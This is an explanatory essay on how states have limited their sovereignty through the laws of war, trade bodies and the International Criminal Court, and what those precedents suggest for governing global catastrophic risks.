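# How states have pooled sovereignty in war, trade and human rights, and what this suggests for governing global catastrophic risks

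## What states give up when they pool sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's recognised authority to govern its own territory without being subject to an outside authority. States have long limited that authority through treaties, and have done so on a much larger scale since 1945. They have accepted rules on how to treat prisoners of war and their own citizens, let foreign inspectors into nuclear plants, argued trade disputes before international panels and, in the European Union, obeyed laws they voted against. People often call all of this "pooled sovereignty", but the term covers several different kinds of commitment, and a state that accepts one may refuse another.

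The differences matter to the debate about global catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war or a very severe pandemic. Some writers on these risks cite the postwar treaties as proof that states could accept similar limits on dangerous technology without a world government to impose them. Whether the treaties support that conclusion depends on what the states gave up in each case, and to whom.

### Four meanings of sovereignty

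Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, distinguished four meanings of sovereignty. Interdependence sovereignty is a state's control over what crosses its borders, such as goods, money, people or disease. Domestic sovereignty covers the authority structures inside a state and how well they regulate behaviour. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which brings the capacity to make treaties. Vattelian sovereignty, named after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority from the state's territory. Most writers call this "Westphalian" sovereignty, after the peace of 1648. Krasner once did too, but the principle that rulers should stay out of each other's domestic affairs came more than a century later.

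Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together", meaning that a state can have some kinds without the others. Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its borders, yet it could still be free of outside authority so long as no foreign power tried to shape its institutions. The communist states of eastern Europe were fully recognised during the Cold War, while the Soviet Union intervened heavily in their governments. Members of the European Union used their legal sovereignty to create by treaty a court with authority over themselves, and so gave up some of their Vattelian sovereignty.

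*Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923) gives the classic answer to whether that kind of spending is a loss of sovereignty or a use of it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, decided the case. In March 1921 the Wimbledon, a British steamship chartered by a French company, arrived at the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia and had banned the transit of arms to either side, so the canal's director turned the ship away. It waited eleven days and then went through the Danish straits instead. But Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it, and Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued. Germany replied that its rights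 as a neutral were an essential part of its sovereignty and that it could not have renounced them in advance.

The Court disagreed. The judges wrote that a treaty does restrict how a state may exercise its sovereign rights, which is a reason to read a doubtful clause narrowly, but that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". They ordered Germany to pay 140,749 francs and 35 centimes within three months, though the Court had no means of collecting the money. Three judges dissented, including the German one. The four governments had also asked for a higher rate of interest if Germany paid late, but the Court refused because it thought it should not even contemplate a state ignoring its judgment.

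This case is an awkward basis for a doctrine of free consent, because Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power. Krasner distinguishes four ways in which states come under outside authority, according to whether anyone ends up worse off and whether each ruler's conduct depends on what the others do. Rulers enter a contract voluntarily, on condition that the other parties keep their side. They also enter a convention, such as a human rights accord, voluntarily, but their conduct does not depend on anyone else's. Coercion uses threats against a weaker state that might still resist, while imposition occurs when the target is too weak to refuse. The text of a treaty may look the same in all four cases.

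Hathaway (2007), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, made a modern version of the Court's argument against American critics who saw international law as a threat to self-government. A state chooses whether to join a treaty, and in most cases it keeps the power to leave. While it stays, Hathaway argued, the outside body's authority is an expression of the state's own authority. Hathaway acknowledged four sources of friction: who within the state gave consent, what happens when preferences change, what happens when the outside body stretches its mandate, and whether unequal power produced the consent. The argument seems right for a treaty that a state can leave easily. It is weaker where leaving would wreck an economy or an alliance, because the right to leave is then mostly formal.

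### How a treaty binds a state

A state consents to a treaty in stages. Its representatives first sign the treaty, which usually settles the text and signals that the government means to join. This kind of signature does not bind the state to the treaty's terms, but the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state becomes bound when it ratifies, and international law lets each state decide what ratification requires at home.

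To ratify a treaty, the president of the United States needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and the House of Representatives does not vote. Hathaway found that in the vast majority of states, the process is functionally the same as for passing a law. Where the two processes differ, a government can sometimes get by treaty what it could not get through its legislature. The complaint that foreigners are making the law is then partly a complaint about the country's own constitution.

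A state may also join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters the effect of a particular provision for that state. Hathaway compares reservations to a limited line-item veto, and they can completely change a treaty's character. The Genocide Convention of 1948 allows any party to take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, but many states ratified it with reservations that refused this, accepting the convention's duties but not the court's jurisdiction. According to Hathaway, the United States attached conditions to its ratification of two major human rights treaties that made the commitments unenforceable. A long list of ratifications is therefore weak evidence of how much states have given up. Some treaties forbid or restrict reservations for this reason, including the agreement that set up the World Trade Organization (WTO).

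Many treaties let a state lawfully withdraw after a notice period. If a treaty has no exit clause, the general rule permits withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give a year's notice.

### Obligation, delegation and pooling

A state can consent to an obligation, to delegation or to pooling. An obligation is a legal duty that a state accepts by treaty, whether or not anyone else can rule on it or enforce it. An extradition agreement between two countries, for example, binds both but puts no outside body in charge. In delegation, states conditionally grant authority to an independent body such as a court, a secretariat or an inspectorate. In pooling, in the strict sense, states make decisions jointly by a vote that can bind those on the losing side. Each state therefore gives up its veto, the power to block a collective decision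 alone.

A government that delegates authority to an independent body risks that body pursuing its own agenda, while one that pools authority through majority voting may be outvoted by governments that want something else. Writers on the European Community, where delegation and pooling went together, tended to treat them as a pair. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, tested whether the two generally go together.

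One study scored 72 international organisations as they stood in 2010, using their treaties, statutes and rules of procedure. The delegation score measured whether the secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, could take the initiative in nine matters, including drafting the budget, proposing policy and suspending a member. The pooling score covered final decisions in six areas and measured whether a majority could make them, whether they bound the members, and whether they still needed ratification at home. Both scores ran from 0 to 1, and they were almost uncorrelated (0.02). One therefore cannot tell whether an organisation's members have kept the veto from the powers of its staff.

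The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for safety and pollution at sea, pools a lot of authority but delegates little. Its members decide on regulations, conventions and the budget by simple majority, which put it in the top tenth of the sample for pooling. Since 1972 it has also relied on tacit consent, under which a member counts as having ratified a new rule unless it objects by a deadline. Yet its staff of about 300 mostly provides secretarial support to committees of governments. The Andean Community, a trade bloc that five South American states formed in 1969, is nearly the reverse. Its secretariat drafts legislation, prepares the budget and can take a member state to the Andean Court, but the member governments make final decisions by consensus. It ranked in the top quarter for delegation and the bottom quarter for pooling. The South Asian Association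 for Regional Cooperation scored zero on both measures.

Hooghe and Marks then compared these scores with other features of the organisations, including how many of 25 policy areas each one handled. Organisations with a broader scope delegated more and pooled less. An organisation with a single task typically allows some form of majority voting in three or four of the six areas of decision-making, while one with 20 policies typically requires unanimity in all but one. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, has a commission with the sole right to initiate policy, but its members decide everything by consensus. Hooghe and Marks suggest that governments want staff to organise a wide agenda because it is complicated, but keep the veto because it can affect domestic politics in unforeseeable ways. Organisations with more members both delegated and pooled more, presumably because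 requiring unanimity among nearly 200 states is likely to cause deadlock. Those with one dominant member delegated less.

If that pattern holds, states would more readily accept majority votes in an agency for one dangerous technology than in an agency for catastrophic risks in general. I would not rely on it too heavily, though.

The study reports correlations at one point in time, and its model explains about a quarter of the variation in delegation and about two-thirds of the variation in pooling. It also leaves out courts, which Hooghe and Marks thought needed separate treatment, although courts and tribunals are the main bodies to which states have delegated authority in trade and human rights. *International authority*, by Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, has since extended the scoring to cover 76 organisations from 1950 to 2019.

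Formal rules can also mislead, as recent events at the IMO show. In April 2025 it approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which combined a fuel standard for ships with a price on their greenhouse gas emissions. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia then blocked its launch (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026), with members voting in October 2025 to delay adoption for a year (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026). Members met again in London and finished on 4 December 2026 without voting on the framework. The Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, explained that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the later work on guidelines and verification (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). Members instead agreed on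 the outline of a new text, which they will negotiate in 2027.

Most countries had backed the framework's core design and a handful were holding it up, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Supporters may still have lacked the votes to adopt it. Either way, the IMO, which is near the top of the scale for pooling, preferred not to outvote its objectors, some of which were very powerful.

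### Why states accept limits at all

The standard explanation starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had cheated. In an arms agreement between two states, for example, each might get a payoff of 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a state that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats, so both cheat and both get 1.

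Compliance can become the better choice when states face the same decision every year. Suppose each state values a payoff next year at a fraction δ of the same payoff today, and responds to any breach by never complying again. Complying forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating now yields 5 this year and 1 every year after, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Compliance is therefore the better choice when δ is at least one half. Under tit-for-tat, each state copies the other's last move, so a cheat who returns to compliance is forgiven. This strategy needs a δ of at least two-thirds with the same payoffs, because its lighter punishment deters only more patient states.

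Compliance that rests on this expectation of a response in kind is called reciprocity. The response can come in a different field. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, a forum essay by a doctoral student in international relations, gives the example of a state that responds to a breach of an arms agreement by raising tariffs. The essay also describes the doubts of realists, who expect states to cheat and to worry about relative gains, so that a deal that benefits both sides may still fail if it benefits a rival more. Reciprocity also requires that each side can detect a breach, which is the purpose of verification. Each side must then have a later opportunity to respond, which might not exist after a breach that released a catastrophic pathogen.

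Reciprocity explains little about human rights agreements. If one government tortures its prisoners, its neighbours gain nothing by torturing theirs, so Krasner classes these agreements as conventions, not contracts. A better explanation may be lock-in, in which a government uses an international commitment to bind its successors. Hathaway takes the idea from the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who argued that governments join international institutions partly to protect the domestic policies they prefer from an uncertain political future. Hathaway also cites research which found that governments were more likely to seek International Monetary Fund agreements when they faced more domestic actors able to block legislation. The loss of freedom is part of what attracts a government in that position, because much of the loss falls on its opponents.

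### The claim about catastrophic risks

Global catastrophic risk has no single definition. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) limits the term to risks that could plausibly kill at least 10% of the world's population. *Title 6—Domestic Security*, of the United States federal code, sets no number and defines it as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, such as severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and threats from emerging technologies. Existential risks are the subset that threaten human extinction or, in most definitions outside that statute, permanent collapse. The broad sense, serious harm on a worldwide scale, is enough for comparing institutions. Rhodes and Kemp found that international law covers several of these hazards, including nuclear weapons and climate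 change, but usually without clear means of enforcement.

*What if states don't listen?*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, argues that this kind of weakness makes many plans for reducing existential risk "completely unworkable" unless states accept some limit on their sovereignty. Its author, who has a background in international relations and law, writes that states fail to act because they don't understand the problem, lack the means to deal with it, lack the incentive, or refuse. Research, aid and lobbying address the first three reasons, but the author found almost no work on refusal.

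The essay also responds to the objection that its argument amounts to advocating a global government, saying that states established "broadly respected" limits through human rights law and the rules of war after 1945 without one. It answers the objection that great powers would ignore any limits by citing the many WTO cases the United States has lost, and argues that members respect the rulings because they accept the system of free trade. The essay grants that powerful states might apply the rules selectively against poor ones, but suggests that this could be worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe. It calls itself a first step and says that a robust case would need at least a book.

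The precedents can help to show that limits on sovereignty are possible, but not that reducing catastrophic risk requires them, which depends on the risks themselves. Even as evidence of possibility, the claim that states have "respected" such limits needs care. A state complies with a rule whenever its conduct matches it, whatever the reason, so it can comply effortlessly with a ban on something it never wanted to do. Effectiveness, the change in conduct that the treaty itself causes, is much harder to establish.

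The essay also attributes to Krasner the view that a state must have all four kinds of sovereignty to be sovereign. Krasner held the opposite, which helps the essay's case because it means a state can accept an outside court and remain a state. Consent is a harder problem for the essay. The Wimbledon judgment and Hathaway's defence of delegation both reconcile treaties with sovereignty on the ground that the state agreed to them. But the essay is mainly concerned with states that do not agree, and a treaty does little to bind a government that never ratifies it. Precedents built on consent may therefore be least useful for those states.

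How far they do carry over depends on the terms of each bargain, and five questions bring those out:

1. What duty did the state accept, and did it keep any part back by reservation?
2. Who judges whether it has kept that duty: the state itself, the other parties, or an independent body?
3. Whom can the other members outvote, and do they ever do it?
4. What follows a breach, and who bears the cost of imposing it?
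5. How does a state leave, and what does it lose by going?

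## The Geneva Conventions and the bans on weapons

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, limit the weapons and methods that armies may use and protect people who are not fighting, such as prisoners, the wounded and civilians. States accepted many obligations under these laws, but they delegated little authority to outside bodies and did not let a majority bind the rest. The treaties also have to work after relations between the parties have broken down, when a state has few sanctions left to threaten its enemy with.

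### What states agreed to

The first Geneva Convention had its origins in 1859, when a Swiss businessman, Henry Dunant, found thousands of wounded soldiers lying without care after the Battle of Solferino. In 1863 Dunant and four other Genevans founded the committee that became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and in 1864 the Swiss government called a diplomatic conference. Twelve states signed a treaty of ten articles. They agreed to care for wounded soldiers of any nationality and to treat military hospitals, ambulances and medical staff as neutral, identified by a red cross on a white background.

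Rules on the fighting itself took longer. A conference in Brussels in 1874 produced only a non-binding declaration. Tsar Nicholas II proposed another conference in 1898, and 26 states met in The Hague from 18 May to 29 July 1899, according to UNIDIR's *The Role and Importance of the Hague Conferences*. The agenda included disarmament and arbitration, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The delegates could not agree to limit armaments, but they adopted a code for land warfare that covered the treatment of prisoners, and most of them renounced expanding bullets and shells designed to spread poison gas. A second conference revised the code in 1907. The code did not bind any state in a war unless all the states fighting had joined it.

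After the gas attacks of the First World War, states signed a protocol in 1925 against the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons. Many ratified it with reservations that let them retaliate with the same weapons, which left little more than a ban on first use. The Chemical Weapons Convention later banned possessing chemical weapons as well. A 1929 convention on prisoners of war was stricter than the 1925 protocol. It bound its parties towards each other even if other states in the war had not joined, and it forbade reprisals against prisoners.

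The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 replaced or extended these rules. The first two protect wounded and sick members of the armed forces on land and at sea, the third protects prisoners of war, and the fourth protects civilians in enemy hands. A captor must house prisoners as well as it houses its own troops in the area, and must send them home without delay once active hostilities end. An occupying power may not take hostages, punish people collectively or deport them.

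Article 3, which is the same in all four conventions, was probably the largest concession, because it covers civil wars. Governments had treated rebels as criminals and their punishment as a domestic matter. Under Article 3, each side in an internal conflict must treat humanely anyone who takes no active part in the fighting, including soldiers who have surrendered. It may not murder or torture them, take them hostage, or execute them without a proper trial. Governments feared that this would give rebels legitimacy, so the article ends by stating that it does not affect the legal status of the parties. No outside body gained the power to decide whether a civil war existed, so a government could deny that it had one.

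The conventions also list "grave breaches", such as wilful killing and torture. Every party must search for people suspected of these acts, whatever their nationality, and either try them or hand them over to another party for trial. A state can therefore try a foreigner for killing other foreigners in a war it had no part in. The list does not include violations of Article 3, so the conventions impose no such duty in civil wars.

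Two protocols followed in 1977. The first forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The second adds protections in civil wars, but only where rebels control territory. More than 160 states have joined each protocol. The United States has signed both but not ratified them, and India, Iran and Israel have not joined either protocol.

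### The Red Cross and the missing court

The ICRC is a private Swiss organisation, but the conventions give it rights against states. In a war between states, its delegates may visit prisoners of war and speak to them without witnesses. It also traces missing people and carries messages between captives and their families. The ICRC normally reports what it finds only to the government holding the prisoners, because a government that expected public criticism might obstruct its visits. States have not given it the power to rule on whether they have broken the conventions.

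Gustave Moynier, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, proposed an international court in 1872, after the two sides in the Franco-Prussian War had accused each other of breaking the 1864 convention. Governments did not take up the idea. The negotiators of the 1949 conventions left trials to national courts and gave the International Court of Justice no automatic jurisdiction over disputes. A party can ask for an enquiry into an alleged violation, but it and its enemy have to agree on the procedure. Governments were reluctant to let foreigners judge their soldiers, and in the recent precedents, the Nuremberg and Tokyo trials, victors had tried the defeated. The International Criminal Court, a permanent court that prosecutes individuals, did not open until 2002.

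### Reciprocity and discipline

Without a court, enforcement during a war falls mainly to the states fighting it. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, the draft of a later book, Morrow (2009) argued that the rules work when each side expects the other to follow them and finds it worthwhile to comply, given how the enemy would respond to a breach. A public treaty helps create that expectation, because a state that ratifies it tells an enemy in advance which limits it accepts.

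A technical companion chapter, Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, shows why expectations matter. Soldiers from two armies meet in pairs, and each one either honours a rule or violates it. Each gets 0 if both honour it and −1 if both violate it. A soldier who honours the rule against a violator gets *V*, while the violator gets *T* − *t*, where *T* is the temptation to violate and *t* is that soldier's reluctance, which varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the army. If *T* is 0.1 and *V* is −1.1, the equations have three symmetric solutions, in which about 11%, about 89% or all of the soldiers on each side violate the rule. The incentives are the same in all three, and only the soldiers' expectations of the enemy differ.

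Governments also have to control their own troops. In the same chapter's model, a soldier who violates a rule is caught with probability *p* and given a punishment of size 1, and so violates it only if *t* is less than *T* − *p*. With *T* at 0.3, 30% of an unsupervised army would commit violations. That falls to 20% if the chance of detection is 10%, and to zero if it is 30%. A government that polices only partially pays for the monitoring and also loses the soldiers it arrests, so it does best either to police enough to deter everyone or, where detection is too expensive, not to police at all. Real armies rarely go to either extreme, but the model suggests why a government might tolerate crimes it did not order.

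Poor discipline can also undermine reciprocity. If soldiers shoot prisoners against orders, the enemy may mistake this for policy and retaliate, and the rule can collapse even though neither government wanted that.

However, relying on fear of retaliation often means relying on the threat of an illegal act. The 1929 convention banned reprisals against prisoners, and the 1949 conventions also banned them against the wounded and against civilians in enemy hands. Retaliation can also continue when it no longer serves any purpose. Morrow describes how, on 15 August 1945, Japanese officers at Fukuoka heard the emperor announce the surrender and then beheaded seventeen captured American airmen under a law meant to deter air raids.

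### Prisoners on two fronts

The treatment of prisoners in the Second World War is the best-known evidence for reciprocity. Germany and its main western enemies had ratified the 1929 convention, but the Soviet Union had not. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's finished book, reports that about 100,000 western prisoners died in German camps, or 4% of those held. More than 3 million Soviet prisoners died, or 57%. According to Morrow, the western powers had shown that they would treat prisoners humanely and Germany reciprocated, while the Soviet Union had given no such signal.

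This explains the western front better than the eastern one. In July 1941 the Soviet government offered, through Sweden, to observe the Hague rules if Germany did the same, and Germany did not accept. Around 2 million Soviet prisoners were dead by early 1942, when the Soviet Union still held relatively few Germans. German policy explains these deaths more convincingly. Nazi leaders had planned a war of annihilation against people they considered racially inferior, had ordered the army to shoot captured political commissars, and intended to feed their troops from Soviet land even if millions starved. The army then captured huge numbers of men after making little provision for them. The Soviet Union's failure to ratify the 1929 convention on prisoners of war gave Germany an excuse, but it probably did not cause most of the deaths.

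German prisoners also fared badly in Soviet camps, with estimated death rates ranging from about 15% to more than a third. Both sides therefore behaved much worse in the east than in the west. In a statistical comparison, this would tend to count as reciprocity, even if ideology, hunger and the scale of the fighting had caused much of it.

### Do the treaties change behaviour?

Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, tested the theory more widely, using Morrow and Jo's (2006) dataset on the interstate wars of the twentieth century. Each case is one side's conduct towards one enemy on one of nine issues, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. Researchers scored the severity and frequency of violations, mostly from the work of historians, and Morrow combined the two scores into four levels of compliance. The 2009 draft gives detailed results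 for wars from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. Of 947 cases with evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% none.

States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those protecting civilians. Morrow attributes the difference to discipline, since soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders supply it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. The military value of breaking each rule probably matters too.

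The two sides in a war usually behaved similarly, and in more than 90% of cases they were no more than one level apart. Retaliation seems to have been quick. After one side's first violation, the estimated chance that the other would commit one within five days was almost five in six, though some of these violations may not have been responses. Morrow found little sign that states answered a breach on one issue with a breach on another. This is some evidence against the idea that a state can always retaliate in a different field, at least during a war.

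Reciprocity also requires two sides that can hurt each other. Morrow looked at seventeen cases in which a state unexpectedly committed frequent major violations early in a war. In at least eleven, the violator stood to gain even if the victim retaliated. Ethiopia had too few aircraft to respond to Italian bombing, for example, and China had no chemical weapons to use against Japan.

When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each responded between 28% and 162% more strongly to the other's conduct, depending on the comparison. Democracies that had ratified also complied more than democracies that had not, whereas ratification alone made little difference to other governments' compliance. Compliance was worst in wars where only one side had ratified. Morrow's draft is not entirely consistent about whether clear rules strengthen reciprocity. It reports no such effect where both sides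 had ratified, but still concludes that legal clarity helps states know when to respond.

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) estimated how many civilians states deliberately killed in all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. It found no evidence that states that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer. The result was the same for democracies, for wars in which both sides had joined, and when the world wars were left out. States killed significantly more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and wars with expansive aims. Valentino and colleagues concluded that governments target civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

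The two studies measured different things, so their seemingly contradictory findings can both be true. Valentino and colleagues counted deaths among civilians, who usually cannot retaliate, and Morrow found the worst compliance on the treatment of civilians. Morrow's main finding is that treaties strengthen reciprocity. Two states that have both ratified may restrain each other, or they may both abandon a rule once one of them breaks it. These effects could cancel out in an average, and Morrow's simplest comparison shows almost no difference between states that had ratified and those that had not.

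Bombing may account for some of the remaining gap. No treaty specifically on aerial bombing was in force during these wars, so Morrow treats it as a separate issue that no state had ratified a treaty on. A democracy that bombed cities is therefore recorded as having no legal commitment. In a count of civilians killed on purpose, the same deaths would presumably be attributed to a party to the Hague or Geneva Conventions. When Morrow excluded bombing, the extra violations by democracies that had not ratified fell by about a third.

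I doubt this fully resolves the disagreement about democracies. Both studies also face the problem that states choose which treaties to join. A government that ratifies may already intend to behave well, so its compliance would not prove that the treaty was effective.

Pressure from other states may help protect victims who cannot retaliate. *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, which also covers 1900 to 2003, found that states killed fewer civilians when countries that had ratified the relevant treaties carried more weight among their allies and trading partners.

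Chilton adds two reasons to expect reciprocity to explain less in future. The 1949 conventions now have 196 parties, so membership is no longer much evidence of what a state intends, and most recent wars have been within states, a type of war that Morrow's data leave out. Armed groups may not accept the rules or have much to gain from them. Hathaway reports that in the war in Gaza, Hamas killed close to 1,200 people and took around 240 hostages in its attack of October 2023, and that Israel's campaign had killed more than 55,000 people by June 2025. Chilton also notes that reciprocity does not easily explain treaties that provide a public good, such as a stable climate. A state that responded to another's emissions by raising its own would harm everyone, including itself.

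### The landmine ban and the right to leave

On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa that bans anti-personnel landmines (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Parties may never use, produce, stockpile or transfer these mines, and must destroy the ones they own. The treaty allows no reservations, so a party cannot keep the right to use mines against an enemy that uses them first. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

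Under Article 20, a party can leave with six months' notice if it explains its reasons to the other parties and the United Nations Security Council. If it is at war when the notice expires, it stays bound until the war ends. A government that thinks it may need landmines therefore has to withdraw while it is still at peace. The Geneva Conventions have a similar rule with a longer notice period, and no state has ever left them.

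Five countries gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the Ottawa Convention on landmines: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. The last withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, and all cited the deteriorating security situation, according to *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) report on Finland's decision. The report gives most weight to what the war in Ukraine had taught Finland about Russian strategy and tactics. The other causes it names include political changes in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy.

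The withdrawals are already changing policy. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined the treaty in 2012, and it now plans to acquire a million (Overton, *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, 2026). Estonia's parliament has lifted a ban on transporting the mines across the country (Ukrinform, *В Естонії скасували заборону на перевезення протипіхотних мін*, 2026). FOI expects difficulties between Finland and Sweden, which cooperate closely on defence, because Sweden is still a party and interprets its duties strictly. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals do not explain the rise, because none took effect until the last days of that year.

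Ukraine could not use the exit clause because it was already at war, so it announced that it had "suspended" the treaty until the war ends. Global Rift reports that Canada, the United Nations and legal experts all maintain that the treaty does not allow this. But the treaty created no court to settle the dispute.

The ban seems to have worked in Finland, which gave up weapons that it later wanted back. But Finland kept the commitment only while war seemed unlikely, and the treaty is meant to restrain states in war. About 160 states are still parties, including Norway, which also borders Russia, so the failure was not general.

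### Autonomous weapons

The landmine ban came about because its supporters gave up on consensus. In 1996, talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 United Nations treaty, produced only partial limits on mines, so a group of states negotiated a full ban elsewhere. The same convention is now the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. It has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), and each has a veto.

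The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Halfway through, 98 states were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Opposition from the United States and Russia prevented this, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia refused even to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). After an all-night session, the parties agreed on 21 November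 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead.

States have not decided whether this instrument will bind anyone. Government experts will work on the text until 2028 and recommend whether it should have legal force, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Its content is also undecided, including which weapons it will cover, how much human control it will require and whether anyone will verify compliance. Turning it into a binding protocol would take another decision by consensus, which Løvold expects to be vulnerable to further delay. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997, but Russia and the United States could again stay out.

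## The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals, not states. It can prosecute a serving president, and it claims authority over some citizens of countries that never joined it. Its members delegated much more power than the parties to the Geneva Conventions, who left trials to national courts. In October 2026 the United States, which is not a member, imposed sanctions on the whole court in response to its claims of authority.

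### From Nuremberg to Rome

International law traditionally bound states, and people who carried out a state's orders answered only to that state. The Nuremberg tribunal broke with this. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union set it up in August 1945 to try leading Nazis. Under its charter, high office did not free a defendant from responsibility, and obedience to orders might reduce a sentence but could not excuse the crime. The judges wrote in their 1946 judgment that "individuals have international duties which transcend the national obligations of obedience". A state could not protect someone by authorising what international law forbade. The tribunal convicted 19 of the 22 defendants and sentenced 12 of them to death.

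Germany had not consented to the Nuremberg tribunal. The judges traced their authority to the powers that had accepted Germany's unconditional surrender, which makes Nuremberg a case of what Krasner calls imposition. The Security Council, the United Nations body responsible for international peace, also created temporary courts for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and Rwanda in 1994 without asking for consent. A permanent court with general authority needed a treaty. Governments negotiated one in Rome and adopted it on 17 July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States, China and Israel were among the seven that voted against it.

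### What the Rome Statute requires

The Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression. War crimes include the grave breaches listed in the Geneva Conventions. A state that joins must accept the statute without reservations.

A member state can refer a situation to the prosecutor, or the prosecutor can open an investigation with the approval of a panel of judges (International Criminal Court, 2021). In both cases, the crime must have taken place on a member's territory, or the suspect must be a member's national. A ship or aircraft registered in a member state counts as its territory. A non-member can also accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, as Ukraine did before it joined in 2025.

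The Security Council can also refer a situation to the court, even if neither link to a member exists. It referred Darfur in Sudan in 2005 and Libya in 2011, but Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014. The council can also halt an investigation or prosecution for twelve months at a time, but this takes a resolution, so no single power can suspend a case.

Under the principle of complementarity, the court acts only where national courts will not or cannot. It must turn down a case if a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it, or has investigated and decided in good faith not to prosecute. National proceedings do not count if their purpose is to shield the suspect, if unjustified delays show that the state does not intend to bring the suspect to justice, or if the country's judicial system has collapsed. After the prosecutor notifies a state, it has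 a month to report that it is investigating. If the state then asks the prosecutor to defer to its investigation, the prosecutor must do so unless the judges decide otherwise. Non-members can also use this procedure, so the United States could keep a case out of The Hague by properly investigating its own soldiers. But the ICC's judges decide whether an investigation is genuine, so foreign judges assess the work of national ones.

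The statute gives no immunity to heads of state. The court has no police, so members must arrest suspects and hand them over, and it cannot hold a trial without the accused. A member can leave with one year's notice, but the court keeps its jurisdiction over crimes committed while the state was a member.

### The dispute over non-members

China, India, Russia and the United States have not joined the court. The United States signed the statute in 2000 but announced in 2002 that it would not ratify it. Only Britain and France have joined among the five permanent members of the Security Council. The other three can still vote in the Council to refer another country's leaders to the court.

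The court can try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory, so staying out does not fully protect a country's citizens. An American soldier who commits a war crime in a member state could stand trial in The Hague. Van den Berg (2026) reported in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* that the United States wants the court's powers to apply only to members' nationals.

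The American objection rests on the general rule that a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. Defenders of the court reply that the statute places no duty on the United States, which need not arrest anyone or hand over evidence. Any country may try foreigners for crimes on its own soil, and members have delegated that power to an international court. The Geneva Conventions, which the United States has ratified, go further because they let any party try a foreigner for grave breaches committed anywhere.

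This reply works well for an ordinary soldier, but less well for a serving president. One country's courts may not normally try another country's sitting head of state, and it is hard to see how members could delegate a power they do not have. The ICC's appeals judges ruled in 2019 that this immunity has never applied in international courts. Many scholars disagree, and the statute bars the court from requesting a surrender that would force a state to violate another state's immunities. Van den Berg reports that several diplomats from member states have said privately that the court's power over sitting leaders of non-members could be "clarified".

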